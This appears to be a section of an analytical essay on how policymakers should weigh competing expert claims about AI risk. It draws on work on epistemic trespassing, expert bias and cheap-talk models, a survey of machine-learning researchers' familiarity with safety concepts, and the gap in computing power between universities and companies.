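A professor with no stake in the answer and full access to an unreleased model might still not know how an economy or a government would respond to it. People who hold the third view consider this the main weakness of the scientists who dominate the debate. When a neural-network pioneer warns of human extinction or rules it out, he is talking partly about machine learning, for which he won his Turing Award, and partly about subjects he may never have studied.

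Eminent scientists have been badly wrong outside their fields. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers funded his promotion of vitamin C and made fortunes from it.

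### Ballantyne's account of epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) named the kind of mistake Pauling made. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who judge questions in another, where they lack competence. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert can still be wrong, as Isaac Newton was about much of physics.

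Most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. To explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need evidence from geology, palaeontology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe spans at least as many fields.

Ballantyne distinguishes three kinds of trespass. Some experts lack both the other field's evidence and its skills, like a computer scientist who has read no biology but insists that AI could never help anyone make a biological weapon. Some have the skills but not the evidence. A machine-learning researcher might be able to analyse employment data but never have looked at any. Others have the evidence but not the skills, such as a professor who has read dozens of reports on cyberattacks but cannot tell which would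 work on a power grid.

Suppose a computer scientist is sure that governments will fail to control AI. She knows that political scientists have studied how governments handled earlier technologies, but she has not read their work. Even if she made no mistake in her reasoning, she has left out evidence that could change her answer, and Ballantyne thinks this alone should make her less confident. Philosophers call this kind of reason for doubt higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well she formed her belief rather than how governments behave.

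Ballantyne contrasts this with a mechanic who runs a quick, reliable test on an engine. The mechanic can sensibly skip a second test that takes hours, because he knows the first is good enough. The computer scientist has no such assurance, because she knows that her question needs more than computer science.

Ballantyne's argument applies equally to someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone and someone who is sure that it won't. It doesn't show that either is wrong, and he leaves open how far their confidence should fall. It also doesn't rule out looking into another field's questions. An expert can also stay within their own field by speaking conditionally, for instance by saying that certain dangers follow if security researchers are right about how easily hackers could steal a model.

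One of the three defences of trespassing that Ballantyne considers is that the other field has nothing useful to contribute. Nobody needs to study astrology before rejecting it, and some critics of AI safety research would say much the same about theories of machines that do not exist yet. Ballantyne replies that people dismiss unfamiliar fields too easily, and that to dismiss one fairly they often have to learn so much about it that they are no longer trespassing.

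An expert who makes claims outside his field may defend them by arguing that evidence from his own field settles the question. He then has to explain why informed people still disagree. Hinton and LeCun can hardly use this defence, because they come from the same field and have reached opposite conclusions about AI's risk to society.

The third defence is that the expert's skills carry over. This defence probably appeals to scientists who were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong. Ballantyne tests it against psychological research on how people apply what they have learned to new problems. In one experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another study, people who had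 solved a medical puzzle failed to solve the same puzzle when the researchers presented it as a military problem.

Skills from one field can partly carry over to another. When an educational psychologist asked people to make sense of conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution, historians of other countries did better than high-school students but worse than specialists in American history. A neural-network pioneer may similarly reason about politics better than most people but worse than a political scientist. Even if all his skills carried over, he would still not know the evidence that political scientists have gathered.

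The philosophers Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that experts who trespass on other fields have the relevant skills and evidence more often than their colleagues recognise. But they add that a trespasser must also know whose opinions to take very seriously. A computer scientist who predicts mass unemployment should therefore be able to name the economists he has read and explain why he disagrees with them.

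### Five fields in one question

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that someone who can assess claims about the evolution of viruses will typically lack the competence to judge whether covid lockdowns do more good than harm. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe also requires more than one kind of expertise.

| Field | Part of the question | What a neural-network pioneer brings |
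|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What will future models be able to do, and will they behave as their developers intend? | Formal training and decades of research |
| Security | Could a model, or a person using one, disable a power grid or make a biological weapon? | Knowledge of the model, but rarely of the target |
| Economics | How fast will firms adopt AI, and who will lose work? | Usually no formal training |
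| Politics | Will governments act in time, or race one another? | Usually no formal training, though some experience of advising officials |
| Forecasting | How likely is the whole sequence of events, and by when? | No special training |

A pioneer of neural networks could be exactly right about machine learning and still leave officials with a very wide range for the risk of catastrophe, because that risk also depends on other fields. Suppose the pioneer gives an 80 per cent chance that companies will build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that such a model would act dangerously. The combined chance is 40 per cent. For the catastrophe to happen, security defences must also fail, and then governments must fail to contain the damage. If each of those chances could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, the overall risk lies between 0.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1)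 and about 32 per cent (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the top figure is about eighty times the bottom one. These numbers are invented, and a real catastrophe could happen by several routes.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun started out in much the same position by this test, since all three made their names in machine learning. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, which may help him compare brains with neural networks but is little help in understanding how states behave. His "maybe a year" warning to Congress depended on the speed of AI research, which he knows well, but also on how quickly the danger would reach the public and how long safeguards take to work. His mistaken prediction about radiologists also depended partly on what hospitals would do.

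LeCun is within his field when he criticises language models. But even if he is right about the technology, having "zero concerns" about extinction also requires him to assume that people will build the safer designs he prefers, and that nobody will use a powerful model to do enormous harm on purpose. Engineers have no special insight into whether either assumption is true.

Company executives are no more expert in societal risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic trained as a physicist, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Sam Altman of OpenAI left university without a degree. These backgrounds matter less than they might seem to, because expertise in Ballantyne's sense consists of evidence and skill rather than certificates. Executives learn a lot about customers, investors and officials from running a large company, and they can question their own security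 staff. But when an executive predicts what AI will do to employment across a country, access to unreleased models helps with only part of the question.

Economists and political scientists can also make claims outside their expertise. An economist who assumes that models will soon stop improving is making a claim about machine learning, and should be as cautious about it as Hinton should be about labour markets.

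### Experts who do not say when they leave their field

Trespassing does more harm when listeners don't notice it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken imagines a local news station interviewing a meteorologist who specializes in the make-up of the atmosphere about global warming. When she answers a question about marine life, viewers naturally assume that she is still speaking as an expert. Gerken proposes that experts in this position should say that they are outside their field, according to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022).

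Satta thinks a disclaimer is too weak for court, and describes a case in which trespassing by expert witnesses helped send a man to prison for attempted murder. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, testifying for the prosecution as experts on HIV, both said the guard could have caught the virus. A professor who ran an HIV research programme told the jury that nobody had shown this to happen. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the other witnesses.

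Satta would bar expert witnesses from testifying outside their field, even with a disclaimer. He argues that jurors may forget the disclaimer after hours of testimony, and that the court's decision to let someone testify as an expert already suggests that the person is one.

A legislative hearing falls between a television interview and a trial. Legislators present the witness as an expert, but no judge will stop him from speaking outside his subject, and they often want his broader opinion. Satta's ban would leave them with nobody to answer some of their most important questions. Gerken's disclaimer is more practical. Hinton could tell Congress that his account of how models learn comes from fifty years of research, but that he speaks about how governments will respond as a well-informed citizen, though legislators might remember his Nobel Prize and forget the disclaimer.

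### The same paper under a laureate's name

A famous name can sway even people who know the subject. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. Both men also co-authored *Nobel and novice*.

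A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some invitations named an author, which could have affected who agreed. Huber and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. The manuscripts these reviewers received showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

Sixty-five per cent of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name recommended rejecting the paper, as did 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's. Only 10 per cent of Inoua's reviewers thought the paper needed minor changes or none, compared with 59 per cent of Smith's. Reviewers also gave the version under the laureate's name higher marks for originality, for how well the data supported its conclusions, and even for its figures and tables.

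The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment could read the paper and were trained to judge it, so they had less need to rely on the author's reputation, though it is reasonable to expect a good paper from a Nobel laureate. Officials who hear Hinton or LeCun usually have neither advantage and may rely on reputation even more, but the experiment did not test officials. It also covered only one paper and one laureate, Smith, who was writing within his own discipline, so it shows the effect of prestige rather than of experts speaking outside their field. If reputation counts for this much inside a field, it could do more damage outside it, where the expert is more likely to be wrong.

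### A survey of what AI experts know about safety research

Machine-learning researchers may be unfamiliar even with the AI risk research closest to their own work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the results of a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics.

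Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The best known was the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. A third of respondents had at most heard of it. For scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 58 per cent had at most heard of the idea. So had 63 per cent of all respondents, and 70 per cent of academics, for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least familiar was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

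The survey's abstract overstates the gap with the claim that only 21 per cent of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the main text, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. If 63 per cent had at most heard of the idea, the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63 per cent had heard of it too.

A researcher can also have thought of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Another standard idea, empirical risk minimisation in the theory of machine learning, was equally unfamiliar to 43 per cent, though most of them presumably use it whenever they train a model.

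People who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

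Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The cause could just as easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In his survey, Field tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning respondents one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely moved, and the differences were too small to be evidence of an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

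The comparison with safety researchers is weaker still. Field puts them at 9.3 per cent of the sample, and his percentages imply only about eight people. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. People who choose a career in AI safety are likely to be worried and well read, so even a few of them could strengthen the correlation across the whole sample. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

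The survey is reasonable evidence that a typical machine-learning academic has not studied AI safety closely, but it is much weaker evidence about the three Turing Award winners. LeCun and Bengio both took part in a public debate about instrumental convergence in 2019, so LeCun's lack of concern cannot be due to never having heard the argument.

### If everyone is trespassing

Defenders of the pioneers can reply that no established field studies whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so there is nobody better qualified to ask. Ballantyne himself suspects that people have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions. The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* warns that a group can take over a subject simply by agreeing to treat one another as experts. A sceptic could say this of AI safety researchers, and could add that Field measured expertise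 partly by asking people whether they knew terms those researchers had coined.

Studying a subject for a long time does not always make people good at predicting it. According to *Too humble for words*, expert judgement is reliable in fields where events quickly and clearly expose wrong predictions. Someone who tries to break into a computer network soon finds out whether the attack worked. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on forecasts of human extinction, so a person who has studied the risk for twenty years may predict it no better than Hinton does.

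This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace Hinton with a supposed specialist in extinction, but it doesn't make Hinton's own forecast more reliable. If everyone is trespassing, then by Ballantyne's reasoning everyone should be less confident, including people who are sure there is no danger. The answer is also weaker for the separate parts of the question, because security and economics have specialists officials can ask.

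*No Trespassing!* argues that laypeople who try to work out which of two experts to trust, for example by comparing their financial interests, come very close to trespassing themselves. This is a serious problem for officials when the judgement is a close one. But checking whether a witness has ever studied economics is much easier, and Satta thinks judges and jurors can often spot the clearer cases of trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record.

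Experts can also learn the other field. When neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele studied enough of their science to judge the claim. Ballantyne praises him but says that few others have done the same. Bengio says he similarly turned his research towards the dangers of AI after ChatGPT appeared. He has founded LawZero and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which suggests that he is serious about the change.

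However, retraining in AI safety does not make Bengio an economist or a political scientist. Ballantyne recommends that a trespasser in this position collaborate with a colleague from the other field, who tests his answer before he relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report* works roughly like this, because many experts contribute to it. When Bengio talks about jobs or cyberattacks in an interview, nobody has checked his answer first, so officials should give the report more weight on those subjects than its chairman's own remarks.

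## How to weigh missing information against a conflict of interest

When an insider who has seen the model contradicts an outside expert, officials have to compare two different faults. The insider may gain from a particular answer, while the outsider, who has less to gain, is partly guessing. Putting both faults on one numerical scale shows officials what they would need to find out, though it won't tell them whom to believe.

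### Random error and bias

Suppose officials want to know what percentage of a set of hacking tasks an unreleased model can complete. An expert's estimate can be wrong because of random error, which is as likely to make it too high as too low, or because of bias, which pushes all of the expert's estimates in the same direction.

Statisticians often measure accuracy by squaring the error, so a miss of 10 points counts four times as much as a miss of 5. If an expert's bias is b and her random error is e, her squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages out to zero, because e is positive as often as it is negative. That leaves a simple sum:

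expected squared error = bias² + average of (random error)²

Officials can subtract a bias if they know its size and direction, so only an unknown bias does harm here. If that bias has a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning it is typically off by roughly 15 points in one direction or the other, its square averages 15², or 225.

The figures in this example are invented. The insider has tested the model, so her random error is typically only 5 points, but her unknown bias is typically 15. She might exaggerate the model's abilities to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. Her expected squared error is 25 + 225 = 250. The outsider must extrapolate from released models, so his random error is 12 points, but his bias is only 5. His expected squared error is 144 + 25 = 169.

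| Whom officials listen to | Expected squared error | Typical miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The insider | 250 | 16 |
| The outsider | 169 | 13 |
| Both, each weighted by the inverse of their error | 101 | 10 |
| The insider, if her bias were half as large | 81 | 9 |
| Ten insiders with the same bias | 228 | 15 |
| Ten outsiders with independent errors | 17 | 4 |
| Ten outsiders whose errors correlate at 0.6 | 108 | 10 |

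If officials can hear only one person, the outsider is the better guide. They do much better by hearing both and giving about 40 per cent of the weight to the insider and 60 per cent to the outsider. The weights don't need to be exact, since a plain average of the two has an error of 105.

A modest change in the insider's bias reverses the ranking. If it is typically 7.5 points instead of 15, her error falls to 25 + 56 = 81, less than half the outsider's. The two experts are equally good when her bias is typically 12 points. So two officials who agree about everything else could trust different experts if one thinks company staff are typically biased by 10 points and the other thinks 15.

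Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes, so ten insiders who share a bias are barely better than one. The average of n equally good experts has an error of E × (r + (1 − r)/n), where E is a single expert's error and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If a single outsider's error is 169 and r is 0.6, the average of ten outsiders has an error of 169 × 0.64 = 108. Even a thousand outsiders could not get it below 101, so officials would do as well to hear one outsider and one insider.

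That result assumes that the insider's errors are uncorrelated with the outsider's. If the outsider got most of his information from the company's publications, he may have picked up its bias too. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the best mixture has an error of about 157, which is hardly better than the outsider's alone.

People who think neither expert understands societal risk would say that the example leaves out the largest error. Suppose officials want to know how much the model will damage the economy, and both experts share a further error, typically 30 points, because neither has studied economics. That adds 30 squared, or 900, to each total, making 1,150 for the insider and 1,069 for the outsider. The choice between them then hardly matters, and officials should look for an economist.

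### What a biased expert can credibly say

In the example, bias distorts an honest person's judgement. An insider may also know the exact answer and slant it on purpose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an insider can tell a decision-maker who knows about the bias. The paper founded the study of what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make.

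Suppose officials must decide how much freedom a company should have to release a model, from 0 (none) to 1 (no restrictions). The best level for the public is t. The company's expert knows t, while officials know only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If officials choose y, their loss is (y − t)². The expert's loss is (y − t − b)², so she always wants b more freedom than officials would grant if they knew t.

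She can't simply tell officials t. If they believed her, she would add b to t and get exactly what she wanted. They would expect this and stop believing her. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without saying that he likes intervening.

An expert's vague statements can be credible when exact ones would not be. When b = 0.05, a fairly small conflict, the expert can credibly use three messages, which might be "restrict it heavily" for any t up to 0.13, "restrict it somewhat" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "release it" above 0.47. Officials respond with the middle of each range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the true value is 0.40, the expert wants officials to choose 0.45. She does better to say "restrict it somewhat", which is honest and leads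 them to choose 0.30, because "release it" would lead them to choose 0.73, which is further from what she wants.

The boundaries must fall where the expert is indifferent between neighbouring messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which adapts the model to test the honesty of chatbots, explains that each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With N messages, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. The scale has length 1, so N messages fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.05, the sum is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the expert can use at most three.

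At b = 0.25, even two messages give a sum of exactly 1, which is too much, so nothing the expert says is informative, although she knows the answer perfectly. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) lists the general limits. Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24, so advice quickly becomes less precise as interests diverge.

The three messages still cut officials' expected squared error on the 100-point scale from 833 with no information to 159. But that is only slightly better than the hypothetical outsider's 169, even though this insider knows the exact answer and has a bias of just 5 points.

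Officials can also lose the information through cynicism. Crawford and Sobel's model always has another possible outcome, called babbling, in which officials ignore everything the expert says, so she has no reason to choose her words carefully. This can happen even when the two sides want the same thing. An official who decides in advance that all company testimony is marketing may therefore give companies no reason to offer anything more informative.

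In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. However, people are more honest than the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), participants conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as expected, but consistently more than predicted. Company scientists may well be more honest than the model predicts too, especially if they care about their reputation among other scientists.

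The model also assumes that the size of the conflict is fixed. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), the conflict grows with a quantity that both sides are learning about, and fewer messages remain credible as that quantity rises. Something similar could happen with AI, because the company stands to lose more money from a restriction when its AI system appears more capable. Its advice could then become least informative when officials need it most.

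### Warnings against one's own interest

In the three-message example, "restrict it heavily" covers a range of 0.13 and "release it" covers a range of 0.53, so the statement the company would rather not make is about four times as precise. Similarly, officials learn more when a car maker says that its brakes are faulty than when it says that they are fine. The same applies to outsiders. Given what each has at stake, Bengio would be especially worth hearing if he said that the danger was smaller than he had thought, and LeCun if he said that ordinary language models were doing better than he had expected.

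Weighing a conflict of interest requires knowing which way it biases the expert, and people disagree about this for AI companies. The companies' warnings about AI go against their interest if they mainly fear regulation, but not if they mainly want to impress investors or obtain rules that hurt their competitors, which LeCun calls regulatory capture. A company could have all three motives at once and speak differently to legislators and investors.

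Officials can judge a warning better by asking what it would lead them to do and who would bear the cost. If a company reports a fault in its own model and officials delay the release, the company loses sales while its rivals gain, so the report is about as clear a warning against interest as a company can give. When a company asks for an expensive licensing system, the cost may fall hardest on smaller firms, so its warning is weaker evidence. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic within ten years may cost the company very little, whatever its motive.

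Actions can be more convincing than statements because they can require giving something up. When Anthropic kept its first version of Claude off the market in 2022, it gave up a chance to win customers before ChatGPT appeared. A company that was only pretending to worry would have had less reason to do this, though the decision doesn't prove that Anthropic was right about the danger.

Evidence that officials can check is better still. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this field, gives the example of a pianist. She can prove that she plays at least as well as she claims by playing, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, AI companies can demonstrate that a model is able to break into a computer network by letting it do so in front of witnesses. Showing that it can't is much harder, because better instructions or tools might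 bring out an ability that the tests missed. Officials can therefore ask for proof of a warning that a model has a dangerous ability, but should expect only partial proof of a reassurance that it doesn't.

A second expert who has seen the same evidence can also keep the first one honest. *Signaling Games* describes conditions under which two informed experts both tell the truth. Their biases must be small compared with the range of decisions open to the person they advise, and that person must be able to respond to conflicting reports in a way that neither expert would like. An independent evaluator working inside the company could serve as the second expert. Professors who have never used the model couldn't, and neither could an engineer from a rival company, because they haven't seen the same evidence.

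A conflict of interest can also affect what insiders find out. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the expert decides how closely to study a question before giving advice, and studying it less closely takes fewer resources. She then passes on everything she knows, because she would not spend resources on information she meant to hide. In that case, the rule that unwelcome statements are more precise need not hold. A company in this position might answer every question truthfully and still have avoided the test whose result it feared. Officials should therefore ask which tests it did not run, as well as what it found.

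### Goldman's tests for a novice facing two experts

Most officials can't put a number on anyone's bias. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what a novice can reasonably do when two experts disagree about a subject the novice can't judge. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their standing and credentials, their interests, and their track records.

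Novices usually can't judge the arguments directly, because the important claims are technical. But they can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first knows more. He warns against mistaking polish for knowledge, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is. The test is also less reliable for frontier models, because an insider whose best evidence is confidential may have to leave an objection unanswered, which will make her case look weaker than it is.

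The number of experts who agree is just as tricky to interpret. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds that it is true. A second expert of the same quality, working independently, doubles them again. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, his agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that the same holds for someone who follows the first expert only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

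Agreement among experts can be evidence even when they have influenced each other. A professor who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument and finds none adds some evidence, while one who signs an open letter because he admires its author adds very little. Officials who receive a letter with 500 signatures would need to know how many of the signatories had examined the question themselves. LeCun, at least, forms his own views, since he disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton, in whose laboratory he once worked.

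Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A Turing Award therefore shows what other computer scientists think of the winner's past research, but officials can't tell from it whether the winner has seen the newest models.

Goldman thinks that if a novice has good evidence of bias in only one of two experts, and nothing else to go on, he should trust the other. He cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on reports about new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for studies funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may reflect companies choosing to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well, rather than bias. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, which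 novices can hardly detect. For example, researchers who compete for money might all exaggerate how strong their evidence is.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something other people don't. Novices can use this test for predictions of what AI models will be able to do next year, but not for predictions of human extinction. Goldman also admits that novices can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts they are judging.

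Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" gives five tests for judging experts. Access to evidence isn't one of them, but one of his examples shows that he thinks it matters. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Academics without access to frontier models are rarely that badly off. They have usually studied earlier models, and may still be right about most of what the newer ones do.

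Goldman wants laypeople to assess the experts and leave the question itself to them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that he had very good reasons for this, since experts have a large advantage over laypeople, but doubts that the approach reliably leads to better-justified beliefs. The doubt is fair when one expert has a conflict of interest and the other hasn't seen the evidence, because Goldman's tests then favor different experts and he gives no rule for weighing the tests against each other.

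### The cruxes

Whom officials should trust depends largely on four things that people can disagree about without either side being unreasonable.

In the invented example, the information outsiders miss gives them a random error of 12 points. The error would be small if each new model were a modest improvement on the last one released, and large if companies were keeping much stronger models to themselves. It also depends on how fast knowledge of the field goes out of date. Officials could measure it by asking outside experts to write down what they expect of the next model, then comparing their answers with the results once independent testers can use it.

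Missing evidence matters only if it could change the conclusion. A professor can argue that companies should report serious accidents without seeing last week's test results. He does need recent results to tell officials that AI models are still too weak to help with a cyberattack, because a single unreleased model could prove him wrong. Claims about the permanent limits of a technology fall in between, since they may follow from general principles but a new model can still contradict them. Officials can ask any outside expert what unpublished result would change his mind. If he can name one, they can ask the company whether it has found that result.

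People who favour insiders and people who distrust them may disagree about how large the insiders' bias is. In the example, the insider is the better guide only if that bias is below 12 points. A rough estimate of the bias could come from comparing what companies claimed before a release with what independent testers found afterwards. That estimate would probably be too low for models that are never released, since customers can't check what staff say about them.

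Finally, outsiders may all be wrong in the same direction. They mostly study the same released models, so if the unreleased ones are consistently stronger, everyone who extrapolates from the public evidence will guess too low, and a large panel will confidently agree on a wrong estimate. Outsiders' past predictions offer some evidence of whether they share a bias. Officials gain a good deal by consulting more outsiders if past errors fell on both sides of the truth, but if most errors were in the same direction, adding another outsider to a large panel would tell them almost nothing, and they would learn more from one insider, even a biased one.

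## The gap in computing power between universities and companies

Outside experts lack evidence about the newest models partly because they can't afford to build anything similar. Companies train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A frontier company may use tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs for a single model, while a university researcher typically has about four. This difference is called the compute divide. It rules out some experiments and has little effect on others, so officials need to know which of a professor's opinions depend on experiments the professor could not run.

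### How much hardware each side has

The best-known estimate of the gap, now out of date, comes from Stanford HAI, which wrote in December 2024 that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. That roughly matches the ratio between Meta, which announced in 2024 that it would buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and Princeton, which announced a purchase of 300 in the same week. The University of Texas at Austin was buying 600, so the ratio between Meta and Texas was about 580. Stanford HAI was arguing for more public money for universities, so it had a reason to choose a striking comparison, though the ratio would have been even higher for most universities than for Princeton.

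Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of 17.1 million H100s, and that this total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The report groups the chips by the company that designed them rather than by owner, so it doesn't show how much of that power universities have compared with companies.

The gap is clearer in counts of new models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies alone produced 87, universities alone produced one, and five came from collaborations between the two. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities alone produced none in 2024. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the list can leave out small models that are scientifically useful.

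*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the usual source on individual researchers, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 per cent had any H100s, then the newest type, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small, and most respondents were PhD students who had heard about the survey through colleagues or social media.

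*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found similar hardware. It searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences for the GPUs they reported using. The median 2025 paper used GPUs rated at a combined 1,248 trillion calculations per second, equal to four A100s, Nvidia's previous generation. That was about 14 times the 2020 figure, which means it grew roughly 1.7-fold a year. The gap has probably widened, because the world total grew almost twice as fast, although the two measures cover different periods. Only about half of the 2025 papers gave enough detail to count, and some had company authors.

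### What a typical academic budget buys

In 2024 a machine with four A100 GPUs cost about $85,000. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated to estimate how long such a machine would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models. The first three rows of this table give their results, and the other rows are rough calculations.

| Task | On four A100s |
|---|---|
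| Train a model with 1 billion weights | 18 days |
| Train a model with 2.8 billion weights | 71 days |
| Train a model with 6.9 billion weights | 170 days |
| Fine-tune the 6.9-billion model on 20,000 worked examples | About 8 minutes |
| Run an open-weight model with 70 billion weights | Fits in memory |
| Run DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights | Does not fit |
| Train a model with 1 trillion weights | About 67 years |

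Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes little computing power because it uses so little text. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A set of 20,000 worked examples with 500 tokens each has 10 million tokens, a thirty-thousandth as many, so training on it would take about 8 minutes instead of 170 days. A real project takes longer, because researchers repeat the run with different settings and some attempts fail, but a student could still get a first result in an afternoon.

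Memory is the main limit on running a large model. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes, enough for a model with 70 billion weights, which needs 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. R1 needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, slightly more than the 640 on an eight-GPU machine that cost just under $200,000 in 2024. A researcher can compress the weights further and accept some loss of accuracy, or pay to use the model through an API.

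The last row assumes that training time grows in proportion to a model's size, that the model uses the same text as Pythia, and that a trillion weights would fit in the machine's memory, which they would not. A trillion weights is about the largest size that companies have reported, but leading companies train on tens of trillions of tokens, which would multiply the 67 years many times over. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which shortens training, but it would still take longer than a doctoral student could wait.

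Part of the academics' disadvantage comes from a lack of know-how rather than money. The smallest model in the table would have taken 41 days with ordinary software settings. Khandelwal and colleagues reduced that to 18 days by testing combinations of known efficiency methods, and they published their code so that others could do the same.

### Questions that need frontier-scale training

A university can't find out on its own whether a new training method still helps in the largest models, or how large a model must be before a particular ability appears. The Conference on Language Modeling tells its reviewers to consider that most researchers lack large computers, and admits that some small-scale results will not hold at a larger scale.

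Explaining why a model works can also require expensive training, because researchers have to retrain it with one thing changed. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images with text, in 2021, people credited much of its success to the way it scored its own errors during training. Controlled experiments later showed that this mattered less than people had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think the delay in getting these results led the field to settle too early on one approach. An official who asked an academic about CLIP before the experiments might well have heard the wrong explanation.

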